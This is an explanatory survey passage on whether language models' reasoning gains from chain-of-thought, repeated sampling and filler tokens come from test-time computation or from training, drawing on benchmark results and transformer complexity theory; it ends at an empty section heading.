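# Test-time computation and training in language model reasoning: how far chain-of-thought and self-refinement depend on what a model has learned

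## How language models spend computation in training and in answering

Test-time computation is the computation a language model uses while answering, after training has fixed its weights. Training computation is the computation used to set those weights. Developers can try to improve a model's reasoning by training it for longer or on better material. They can also have it write out steps, revise a draft, or attempt the same problem many times, without changing its weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from later training stages and extra computation during use, whereas earlier ones came mostly from bigger models, more data and more initial training. Researchers disagree about how far the gains from test-time computation depend on training.

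A language model is a neural network that continues text. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network passes these through layers of connected nodes. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, or parameter, and current models have billions of them. For every token in the vocabulary, the network outputs the probability that it comes next. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 runs, and each run involves roughly the same amount of arithmetic, whether the next token is a comma or the last digit of a hard sum. Because the pick is random, the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how varied the picks are.

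### The stages of training

Pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, runs the network over a very large body of text and adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because it supplies its own training signal (Xiao and Zhu, 2026, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory, credits this stage with giving the model linguistic knowledge, factual information and "nascent reasoning abilities". But a pre-trained model does not reliably do what a user asks. It continues a question the way similar text would, so it may respond with another question.

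Mid-training keeps the pre-training objective of predicting the next token but uses a smaller, better and more specialised mix of data, often heavy in mathematics, code and worked solutions. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that developers use the term for quite different things, from adding languages and long documents to changing the learning rate. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) defines the stage by its purpose, which is to prepare a model for the reinforcement learning that follows. A base model is a model after pre-training and any mid-training, so a recent one may already have been trained on a great deal of explicit step-by-step reasoning.

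Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to imitate chosen example answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but it now predicts only the answer, given the question, whereas in pre-training it predicted all of the text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the result as coherent output that fits the user's intent. If the examples contain long written reasoning, the model learns to produce that too. The examples often come from a stronger model, in which case the procedure is called distillation.

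Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model without example answers to imitate. The model attempts a problem, usually several times, a program checks each final answer, and an update to the weights makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) contrasts this method, in which a rule compares the output with a reference answer, with the older reinforcement learning from human feedback, which takes its reward from a second network trained on people's preferences. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose training ends with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Its developers chose the method because every problem in their set had an unambiguous automatic check, so they did not need a learned reward whose noise might swamp the signal. If every attempt at a problem fails,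 the update has no successful attempt to favour.

Most developers publish only the finished model, so it is hard to see how much each stage changes. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception, because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and the intermediate versions in *Olmo 3*. The table follows the 32-billion-parameter model. The maths suite is a set of tests for base models. AIME 2025 is a hard school mathematics competition, on which the finished model may write up to about 32,000 tokens per answer.

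| Stage of Olmo 3 32B | Material | Maths suite (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.5 trillion tokens | 48.4 | – |
| Mid-training | two runs of 100 billion tokens, merged | 69.7 | – |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens | 61.4 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 2.25 million examples | – | 66.2 |
| Preference tuning | pairs of better and worse answers | – | 70.7 |
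| Reinforcement learning | 750 steps | – | 72.5 |
| Longer reinforcement learning | 2,300 steps | – | 78.1 |

Mid-training raised the maths score by 21 points with a small fraction of the amount of data used in pre-training, and the developers deliberately included written reasoning in that data. Part of the gain then disappeared when they taught the model to handle long texts. Ettinger and colleagues used preference tuning because imitation had stopped helping. When they fine-tuned the model further on reasoning written by another strong model, Qwen 3 32B, its scores fell, but training it to prefer the same reasoning over worse answers still helped. The two score columns are on different scales, so the table doesn't show how much of the final ability came from each stage. The computation is easier to divide by stage. Pre-training took about 40,000 GPU-days, and the extra run of reinforcement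 learning that raised the AIME score from 72.5% to 78.1% took about 4,700.

### Ways of spending computation on an answer

Once a model's weights are fixed, the remaining way to use more computation is to run the network more times than a plain answer needs. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines test-time scaling roughly this way. The extra runs can extend one chain of reasoning or produce many separate ones.

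The simplest way to lengthen a model's single attempt at a problem is a chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, obtained one by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. One of their test problems concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Prompted with examples that gave only answers, the model replied 27. Prompted with examples that showed their working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3, then that 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. To answer directly, the network has to do both operations before it writes the first digit of the answer. With a chain of thought, it writes the 3 first and takes it as input on every later run, so the addition starts from a result that is already in the text.

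Wei and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the steps' content from that of the additional runs of the model. They had LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, write a row of dots before answering, one for each character in the equation the problem called for. Accuracy was about the same as without any steps, as it was when the model gave its answer first and its reasoning afterwards. So the steps helped that model only when they had meaningful content and came before the answer. Nobody had trained LaMDA to use dots, though, so the test does not rule out that another model could. A reasoning model is one that has had training like Olmo 3's, and it writes a long chain of thought without any examples in the prompt.

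A model can also spend more computation on an answer by drafting and revising. It writes an answer, criticises it, and then writes a new version, and it may repeat this several times. Self-Refine, the best-known procedure of this kind, uses the same model for all three steps.

Repeated sampling instead asks the model the same question many times, and randomness in how it picks tokens produces different attempts. One way to choose among them is a majority vote, also known as self-consistency, which returns the most common final answer. Voting requires answers that a program can compare, such as whole numbers or multiple-choice letters. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that it does not work for free-form output like computer code, where two correct attempts may share hardly any lines. The alternative is to score each attempt with a verifier and return the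 highest-scoring one. This is called best-of-N sampling, and *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes it as the most popular verifier-based method. A verifier may be a set of software tests, a proof checker, or another model trained to grade answers, and these vary greatly in reliability.

How much a model gains from making many attempts at a problem depends a good deal on how one attempt is selected. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex-S, an OpenAI model fine-tuned on code, on 164 short programming problems. Codex-S solved 37.7% with one attempt per problem and 77.5% with 100 attempts when each problem's own tests were used to select one. Selecting the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token gave 44.5%, so this method missed most of the improvement that the 100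 attempts made possible.

Some methods mix parallel and sequential computation. Tree search, for example, branches over possible next steps and follows the promising ones. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) lists it with the parallel methods, while *CLUE* (2025) lists it with the sequential ones.

### What training and answering cost

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual estimates. In a model with N parameters, the forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. This takes about 4N operations per token because, as *CWM* (2025) explains, it has to compute gradients for both the weights and the inputs. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token,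 or 6ND for a run on D tokens. Answering needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2N operations per token processed.

Olmo 3 32B has N = 32 billion parameters and D = 5.5 trillion training tokens, so pre-training it took roughly 10²⁴ operations. Generating one token takes 64 billion operations, and a 32,000-token chain of thought takes about 2 × 10¹⁵. Pre-training therefore used about as much computation as 500 million answers of that length. Dividing 6ND by 2N leaves 3D, so pre-training a model of any size takes as much computation as processing three times its training tokens in use. For a single question, writing a chain of 5,000 tokens takes about a thousand times as much computation as writing a five-token answer, and 128 attempts take about 128 times as much as one.

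For reasoning models, the formulas need two corrections. Reinforcement learning takes more than 6N operations per token, because the model has to generate each attempt before it can learn from it. Both formulas also leave out attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the tokens before it, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues' formulas imply that the ratio of this omitted computation to 2N is roughly the text length in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width, which is the number of values that represent a token inside the network. For a width of 5,000, the omitted computation is under 2% of 2N at the 1,024 tokens they worked with and over half of 2N at 32,000 tokens. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) keeps the two operations per parameter and counts attention separately.

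### What it means for a model to be able to solve a problem

The standard measure for repeated sampling is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In practice nobody knows p. Chen and colleagues draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

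1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible draws of k samples that contain no correct one. They average the result over the problems in a test. It may seem simpler to put c/n in place of p in the first formula, but that gives a biased figure. Take a problem with a true success rate of 10% and estimate pass@10 from ten samples. The true value is 65%. Over many repetitions of the experiment the shortcut averages about 49%, and the estimator above averages 65%. It does assume that the samples are independent draws and, for a stable figure, that n is fairly large relative to k, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. Successive drafts in a revision loop are not independent, so the formula does not apply to them.

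This measure rises quickly with the number of attempts, even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of 128 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^128, or about 92%. One of the sample problems in Chen and colleagues had a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, and 100 attempts at it would include a correct program 39% of the time.

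Whether a model can solve a problem it gets right on 2% of attempts depends on how it is used. A single attempt will probably fail. In 128 attempts, the correct answer turns up about two or three times, which is enough if a reliable checker can identify it. A majority vote would probably still fail, because the correct answer loses to any mistake that recurs more often. A high score over many attempts also doesn't necessarily show ability, since blind guessing on a question with four options scores 94% at pass@10.

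Average test scores have the same ambiguity. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, while another always solves the same two problems and never solves the other 98. Both have a pass@1 of 2%, but with 128 attempts per problem the first scores about 92% and the second still scores 2%. If training raises a model's pass@1, that alone doesn't show whether the model can now solve problems it couldn't solve before or has become more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally.

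### The question in dispute

There are three views on why a model with fixed weights does better when it computes for longer. The first is that test-time computation is itself a source of ability, which lets a model solve problems it would otherwise fail and can replace some further training. The second is that test-time methods add no abilities and only bring out those the model gained in pre-training. The third is that training on worked reasoning, whether by imitation or by reinforcement, creates the ability to reason at length, and that extra steps help little without that ability.

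## The view that test-time computation is a separate source of ability

Researchers who regard test-time computation as a separate source of ability have both experimental and mathematical evidence. In experiments, a model with unchanged weights solves many more problems when it writes out steps or makes repeated attempts. Mathematical results show that a model that answers at once can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence, regardless of its training, and that writing out steps lets it perform more. The experiments came first, and the best-known ones used models that are now several generations old.

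### Gains from prompting alone

Wei and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompting on five families of models, with 350 million to 540 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, worked examples in the prompt more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models. The gain was larger on more complicated problems, and very small or negative on problems with a single step. We would expect this if the steps supply computation that a direct answer lacks. But only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more benefited. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

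The worked examples might have taught the models something about the task, so *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) removed them. The researchers added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write out its reasoning. They then ran the model again on the question and that reasoning, followed by a phrase asking for the final answer. With text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned GPT-3 model from OpenAI, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on the arithmetic test MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight examples without reasoning raised MultiArith accuracy only to 33.8%, so most of the improvement came from the steps. Eight examples with reasoning raised it to 93.0%.

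Some other gains in the same experiments are less reliable. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the sentence seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when Kojima and colleagues asked for the answer with a different phrase, the model scored 54.3% without any reasoning, so the low starting score came from the original phrase. The MultiArith result hardly changed under the same check. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6% with the sentence added.

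A single fixed sentence contains no information about how to solve a particular problem, so text-davinci-002's improvement must have come from its weights and the additional runs of the network. Kojima and colleagues stressed the weights, writing of "zero-shot knowledge hidden inside LLMs". Their result therefore supports the view that prompting brings out existing abilities at least as well as it supports the view that test-time computation is a separate source of ability. Today's reasoning models no longer need such a sentence.

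### Gains from repeated attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) proposed repeated sampling as a way to scale computation, alongside larger models and longer training. They measured coverage (average pass@k), the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a model has to fix real faults in software projects, and each project's own tests check the fix. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, solved 15.9% of these problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which combined two stronger models, solved 43% with one attempt. Newer coding models solve more than 56% in a single attempt, but the result still shows how much repeated sampling can raise a weak model's score without changing its weights.

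Coverage rose fairly regularly with the number of attempts. Brown and colleagues modelled coverage c after k attempts as

c ≈ exp(a·k^b)

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to each model and task. For example, the two SWE-bench figures give a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. The formula then predicts 27% for five attempts, and Brown and colleagues measured 29.6%. They found the fit close on most tasks, but poor for one model on formal mathematics.

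As with Codex-S, most of the gain disappears without a reliable way to recognise a correct attempt. On a sample from MATH, a set of competition problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues chose one answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

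Like any pass@k score, coverage also rewards blind guessing. Brown and colleagues point out that any model that gives every sequence of tokens some probability would reach perfect coverage with unlimited attempts. Pythia-160M, a very small model, went from 0.27% on MATH with one attempt to 57% with 10,000, but some of these successes may be lucky guesses because only the final answers were checked. Lucky guesses are much less likely to produce a software fix that passes tests. To have an even chance of solving a problem within 250 attempts, a model needs about a 0.3% chance of success on each one, and random text would succeed far less often.

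Training determines that success rate. Brown and colleagues gave all eight models of the Pythia family, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, 10,000 attempts at each problem in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and none of the models solved any. Gemma-2B, which is smaller than several of the Pythia models, solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training. They also plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts and found that the curves for models in the same family had the same shape but were shifted sideways. Within a family, then, a better model reaches a given coverage with fewer attempts. Sampling can make up for some difference in training, by an amount that depends on the task, but only if the model's success rate is above zero.

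### Why written steps extend what a model can compute

Repeated attempts only draw again from the same distribution of answers. A chain of thought can do more, and the argument for this rests on the structure of the transformer, the type of network used in nearly all language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Within one run, each layer computes its values at a position in the text only from the values of the layer below, at that position and earlier ones. In a 50-layer network, a result can therefore pass through at most 50 successive stages before the network outputs a token. A longer prompt gives each layer more positions to process in parallel but adds no stages.

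A model can get around this limit by writing a token, because the next run takes in that token at the first layer and can use every layer to continue the computation. Writing T tokens increases the number of successive stages roughly T-fold.

Complexity theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, or the number of operations that must be done in sequence. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input grows, using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates that can each take any number of inputs. The number of gates may grow only polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of the input length). Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the number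 of bits in its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how this changes with the number of written steps. In the table, n is the input length.

| Written steps | What transformers can solve at most | What suitable weights can certainly solve |
|---|---|---|
| About log n | Problems that need memory of only about log n | No concrete problem known where the steps help |
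| Proportional to n | Problems solvable in roughly n² time and with memory proportional to n | Any problem a finite-state machine can solve |
| Polynomial in n | P, the problems solvable in polynomial time | All of P |

A finite-state machine moves among a finite number of states as it reads its input one symbol at a time. The results in the last column come from a construction in which each written token records one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with a memory tape. To read the tape, the transformer adds up the recorded movements to locate the machine's head, finds the last time the head was there, and retrieves what the machine wrote.

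The construction uses idealised components. Each attention head must attend equally to the positions it selects, no position may attend to itself, and the normalisation step in each layer must work on a chosen part of the values. Merrill and Sabharwal's upper limits also hold without the last two assumptions. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) cite a newer proof that transformers with ordinary softmax attention, which real models use, can also simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited.

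Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, instead assumed constant precision, with rounding after every operation, because real hardware stores numbers with a fixed number of bits. Without written steps, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates. For long enough inputs, it cannot decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. With T written steps, a transformer of constant depth can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. Each token gives the output of one gate, attention fetches the values that the next gate needs, and the rest of the layer computes that gate. The number of values that represent a token has to grow with the logarithm of the input length so that the network can tell positions apart.

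A few steps are not enough for this. For an input of length n, a chain of log₂ n tokens, each either 0 or 1, can take only n different values, and a circuit of fixed depth can check all of them in parallel. Li and colleagues used this argument to show that logarithmically many steps leave a transformer within AC⁰, or within TC⁰ if its precision grows with log n and its numbers have no exponent.

With constant precision, the separation is proved, because AC⁰ lacks some problems that longer chains can solve. With logarithmic precision, it depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ doesn't contain every problem in P. Complexity theorists generally believe this conjecture, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has proved it.

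### A worked example

Composing permutations is a standard example of a serial problem. Suppose five objects, numbered 1 to 5, stand in a row. Each instruction reorders the row by listing the objects' current places in their new order. For example, 23451 means that the object in second place moves to first, the object in third place moves to second, and so on, with the first object moving to the end. Start from 12345 and apply the instructions 21345, 23451 and 31245 in turn. The first instruction swaps the first two objects, which gives 21345. The second instruction moves the first object to the end, which gives 13452. The third instruction moves the third object to the front, which gives 41352.

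A chain of thought solves this by writing down the current arrangement after every instruction. Each step needs only the last arrangement and the next instruction, so later steps are no harder than earlier ones. A model that answers immediately has to combine the whole list within its layers. It can save depth by combining neighbouring instructions in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, which takes seven rounds for 128 instructions. But longer lists need more rounds, and the model's number of layers is fixed. Counting how often each instruction occurs doesn't help, because their order matters. Li and colleagues show that no transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision (again without exponents) can solve the problem at every length without written steps, unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it.

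To check whether this matters in practice, Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on lists of permutations. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than picking one of five objects at random. With steps, even shallow networks did well. Training on a chain also gives a model more information than training on answers alone, so they trained a third group to predict the intermediate arrangement at every position, without being able to feed its predictions back in. This group did worse than the models with chains, and much worse when the networks were shallow. But on addition modulo 7, where the order of the numbers doesn't matter, the third group did well at moderate lengths.

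He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, give this argument its strongest form, since their bounds hold for every transformer regardless of its training. They replace the chain a model has written with something that doesn't depend on the chain's contents, such as filler. The model is then left with a fixed number of runs, which amounts to a circuit of fixed depth. Its accuracy can be no higher than the best accuracy of any such circuit, which they call the ceiling of the task. For lists drawn from a set of 60 permutations of five objects, the ceiling equals the guessing rate of 1 in 60 once the list is long enough, assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Four-layer models that He and colleagues trained to write every intermediate result solved lists of up to 128 permutations without an error. With the chain replaced, they scored between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected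 from guessing.

If the conjecture is right, then for some problems no amount of training can replace computation at the time of answering, as long as the number of layers stays fixed. This computation has to grow with the size of the problem, but it does not have to be text, since a model can also gain depth by running the same layers repeatedly.

### What the theorems leave to training

The proofs of what chains can do establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In Li and colleagues' construction, the weights store a description of the entire circuit. The values that mark each position also encode which gate comes next and where its inputs are, and the weights may even differ for every input length. The written steps carry out a procedure that the weights already contain. This supports the claim that some problems require test-time computation, but it also makes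 the benefit depend completely on what the weights hold.

Theorists have studied this second part much less. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) observes that much of the literature deals with what transformers can express rather than what they can learn. Kolaitis and Sengupta call linking the formal results to trained models a central challenge for the field.

Experiments by He and colleagues show how wide the gap can be. They gave the permutation problem in ordinary language to Qwen3 models, open-weight reasoning models from Alibaba, and listed the result of every possible move in the prompt. In principle, a chain with one short step per move is enough for a list of any length. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, got 62% right with four moves and 29% with eight. Beyond eight moves, no model scored more than 7.5%, even with its full chain. A four-layer network had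 learned the same procedure perfectly. The general-purpose model, thousands of times larger, had enough depth and tokens to carry it out but had not learned to apply the steps reliably.

Without a chain of thought, none of the Qwen3 models scored above 3%, even with only four moves. He and colleagues count this as agreement with their theory. But lack of depth is an unlikely explanation, because their own eight-layer network, trained on the task, could track about 110 permutations in a single run. The Qwen3 models also failed on a version of the task where order doesn't matter, which a circuit of fixed depth can solve perfectly. The theorem limits what a model can do with long inputs, but on short ones a model usually fails well before that limit because of what it has or hasn't learned.

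Written steps can also help a model learn, which makes it harder to credit their benefit to training or test-time computation alone. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) builds on proofs that transformers need far fewer examples to learn a certain task if the examples include intermediate steps. The task is to say whether a secret selection of bits contains an odd number of ones. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), training with chains of thought improved accuracy on comparing and sorting, and allowed the model to learn a sequential composition task that it could not learn without them. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that transformers can learn step-by-step reasoning without example chains, from rewards for final answers alone, but only with the right training data.

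### Additional computation without written reasoning

If computation were the source of ability, extra tokens might help a model even if they had no content. LaMDA gained nothing when Wei and colleagues had it write dots. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) investigated whether this was a limit of transformers or of LaMDA's training.

The experiment used a problem called 3SUM. The input is a list of short digit strings, and the question is whether any three of them add up to zero in every place, counting only the last digit of each sum. With 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10 in both places. The work splits into many small, independent parts, so each dot can stand for one pair of strings. One layer adds up the pair, the next checks whether a third string brings the sum to zero, and the final position checks whether any dot has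 a match.

Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer network with 34 million parameters on ten million examples. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, the version with extra dot tokens scored 100%. The version without them scored 66%, close to chance, despite training for five times as long. For such problems, then, the additional positions help regardless of which tokens fill them.

But the network learned to use the dots only with particular training data. Half of its training examples had dots, and the other half had written solutions that went through the pairs one by one, using steps that the network could also do in parallel over the dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, with slightly longer lists, it scored about 71%, no better than without dots. They also tried written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as in most human reasoning. In eight of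 nine training runs, the network learned nothing it could transfer to the dots.

Dots also can't do everything that written steps can. They are fixed in advance, so they can't carry a result from one run of the model to the next. They make the computation wider but no deeper, and a transformer with polynomially many dots stays within TC⁰. For example, it could not use dots to compose long lists of permutations unless the conjecture about TC⁰ is false.

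Pfau and colleagues expected the models of 2024 to gain little from filler, but suggested that later models might gain more. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that some already did. Greenblatt gave models fairly easy competition problems and required an immediate answer, with or without a row of filler numbers counting up to 300. With the filler, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, improved from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem five times had the same effect. The wording of the prompt doesn't seem to be the reason, since the score was also 51% when the prompt described the numbers as distractors. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed no clear gain on generated arithmetic problems. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, fell from 53% to 32% on the same arithmetic with filler, but rose to 68% when Greenblatt repeated the problem.

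In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open-weight models that had not been trained to use filler. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Brauer and colleagues decoded the network's internal values at the dots and found the intermediate results of the calculation. To test whether the model used these values, they copied them from one problem into another. The answer to the first problem rose from about 236th to 15th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The intermediate results appeared in the same order, from lower to higher layers, as when the model answered without filler. With a written chain, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler thus seems to spread one ordinary run of the network over more positions,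 as the theory suggests.

These experiments weaken the inference, drawn from LaMDA's results with dots, that additional computation doesn't help without meaningful steps. But the ability to use that computation still depends on training. Pfau and colleagues' network needed carefully matched examples to learn it, and some recent models learned it from their general training, though nobody intended them to.

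Wei and colleagues' size threshold raises the same issue for chains with meaningful steps. Every model in their experiments could write additional tokens, but only the largest, which had also taken the most computation to train, wrote steps that helped. Those who hold that test-time methods bring out abilities from pre-training infer that the smaller models had too little ability to bring out, while those who credit training on worked reasoning infer that these models had never learned to reason in steps. Later results fit the second explanation well. The smallest model that He and colleagues tested on mathematics has 1.5 billion parameters, far below the old threshold, and learned from reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. When He and colleagues replaced the reasoning chains of this model and three larger reasoning models with filler, their scores on MATH-500, a selection of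 competition problems, fell by 52 to 60 percentage points.

Part of that loss may have occurred because these models had learned to reason before answering and were not used to answering directly. Even so, a defender of the first view can point out that the models still needed the chain after training. The largest of the four models solved 33% of the problems without its chain and the weakest solved 13%, but the chain raised both scores by about the same amount.

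## The view that test-time methods bring out what pre-training supplied

A prompt, a different way of choosing tokens or a brief fine-tuning run adds very little information to a model but can raise its scores a great deal. Some researchers conclude that the model already had the ability to reason. In pre-training, a model learns to continue worked arithmetic, proofs, programs and arguments, but not to produce them on request. On this view, test-time methods get the model to produce them.

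The argument relies on a distinction between latent and usable abilities. An ability is usable if the model shows it in ordinary use, for example in a single attempt at a plainly worded question. It is latent if the weights support it but it rarely appears without intervention. A model that solves a problem on 2% of its attempts has a latent ability to solve it. Demonstrating a latent ability requires an intervention that brings it out, so the evidence is only as strong as the case that the intervention didn't supply the ability itself. For example, a thousand worked solutions might teach a model algebra, which a single added word can't do.

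### What a model could learn about reasoning from ordinary text

Writing out steps can help a model even though it adds no new facts. The proofs about transformers explain this by the number of operations a model can do in sequence, while *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) looks for an explanation in the training data. Most texts deal with a few closely related things. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate there, but the page on France probably doesn't mention the climate of Paris. A model asked about the climate of France's capital does better to write first that the capital is Paris, because both parts of its answer then resemble something it has read.

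The same idea can be put in terms of probabilities. Suppose A influences B, B influences C, and A has no other connection with C. Then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) · P(B | A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. A model that has often seen A with B, and B with C, can estimate everything on the right. If it has never seen A with C, it can't estimate the left side directly.

Prystawski and colleagues proved that when variables form a chain and a model has seen only neighbouring pairs, going through the intermediate variables gives a less biased estimate than estimating directly. Their proof assumes a training objective that pulls every estimate partway towards a uniform guess. For example, suppose A, B and C form a chain, each is 0 or 1, and each equals the one before it 90% of the time. If A is 1, the true probability that C is 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model that has never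 seen A and C together guesses 0.5. If it has learned each link only halfway, estimating 0.7 instead of 0.9, then going through B gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, which is still far from 0.82 but closer than 0.5.

They then tested the idea on transformers. They generated networks of 100 two-valued variables joined by random links, and trained a ten-layer model from scratch on each of ten networks. Each training sample listed the values of a few variables that lay close together. In every network, 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared together in a sample, and they tested whether the model could predict one variable in such a pair from the other. The models were much more accurate when they first wrote out the variables in between. They did about as well when they chose which variables to write, but writing out irrelevant variables didn't help.

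Reasoning in steps lost its advantage when Prystawski and colleagues changed the training data. If the samples showed nearly all the variables at once, answering directly was about as good. If the samples grouped variables that had little influence on one another, the model learned no reliable links to chain together. Local samples also made training more efficient. A model that was trained on them and used steps matched the true probabilities closely after about 120 million tokens, while a model that answered directly needed more than three times as much training, even though its samples included the pairs in question.

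Nobody fine-tuned these models or showed them how to reason, so they learned both the links and the habit of writing useful intermediate values from prediction alone. But they had not learned the probability they arrived at. They reached it by using written steps to combine links stored in their weights, so the result fits equally well with the view that test-time computation is a source of ability. The experiment was also easy in one respect, because a chain of variables and values looks exactly like the training samples, whereas a real model often has to depart from the most common kind of reply before it starts to reason.

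What real models draw on is harder to find out. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The exact way to measure how a document influenced an answer would be to remove it from the training data, train the model again and compare. That is far too expensive, so they used an approximation called an influence function:

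influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, f measures how probable the model makes its answer, L is its prediction error on the document, and H describes how the total training error curves as the weights change. The score is high if learning the document shifts the weights in a way that makes the answer more probable.

Ruis and colleagues scored five million pre-training documents for their influence on answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each of two models. The reasoning questions asked for two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or the solution of a linear equation. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. They contained the answer to only two of the reasoning questions for the smaller model and none for the larger, although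 many of the intermediate results appeared elsewhere in the five million documents.

The documents that mattered for reasoning tended to show a method. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others that used different numbers. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or mathematics for calculating a slope. Pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming material, were ten times as common near the top of the rankings as in the data overall. The models therefore seem to have learned procedures from pre-training and applied them to new numbers, rather than looking up answers.

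Ruis and colleagues searched five million documents, a small sample of the training data, and may have missed the most influential ones. They think this unlikely to explain their results, since the documents they found are so plainly relevant. The questions were also easy, chosen from types that the models got right at least 80% of the time, and fine-tuned versions of the models wrote the answers. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tested the importance of procedures more directly, by training models on abstract, structured data before any ordinary text. This improved what the models later learned from language, code and mathematics.

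### Reasoning that ordinary decoding misses

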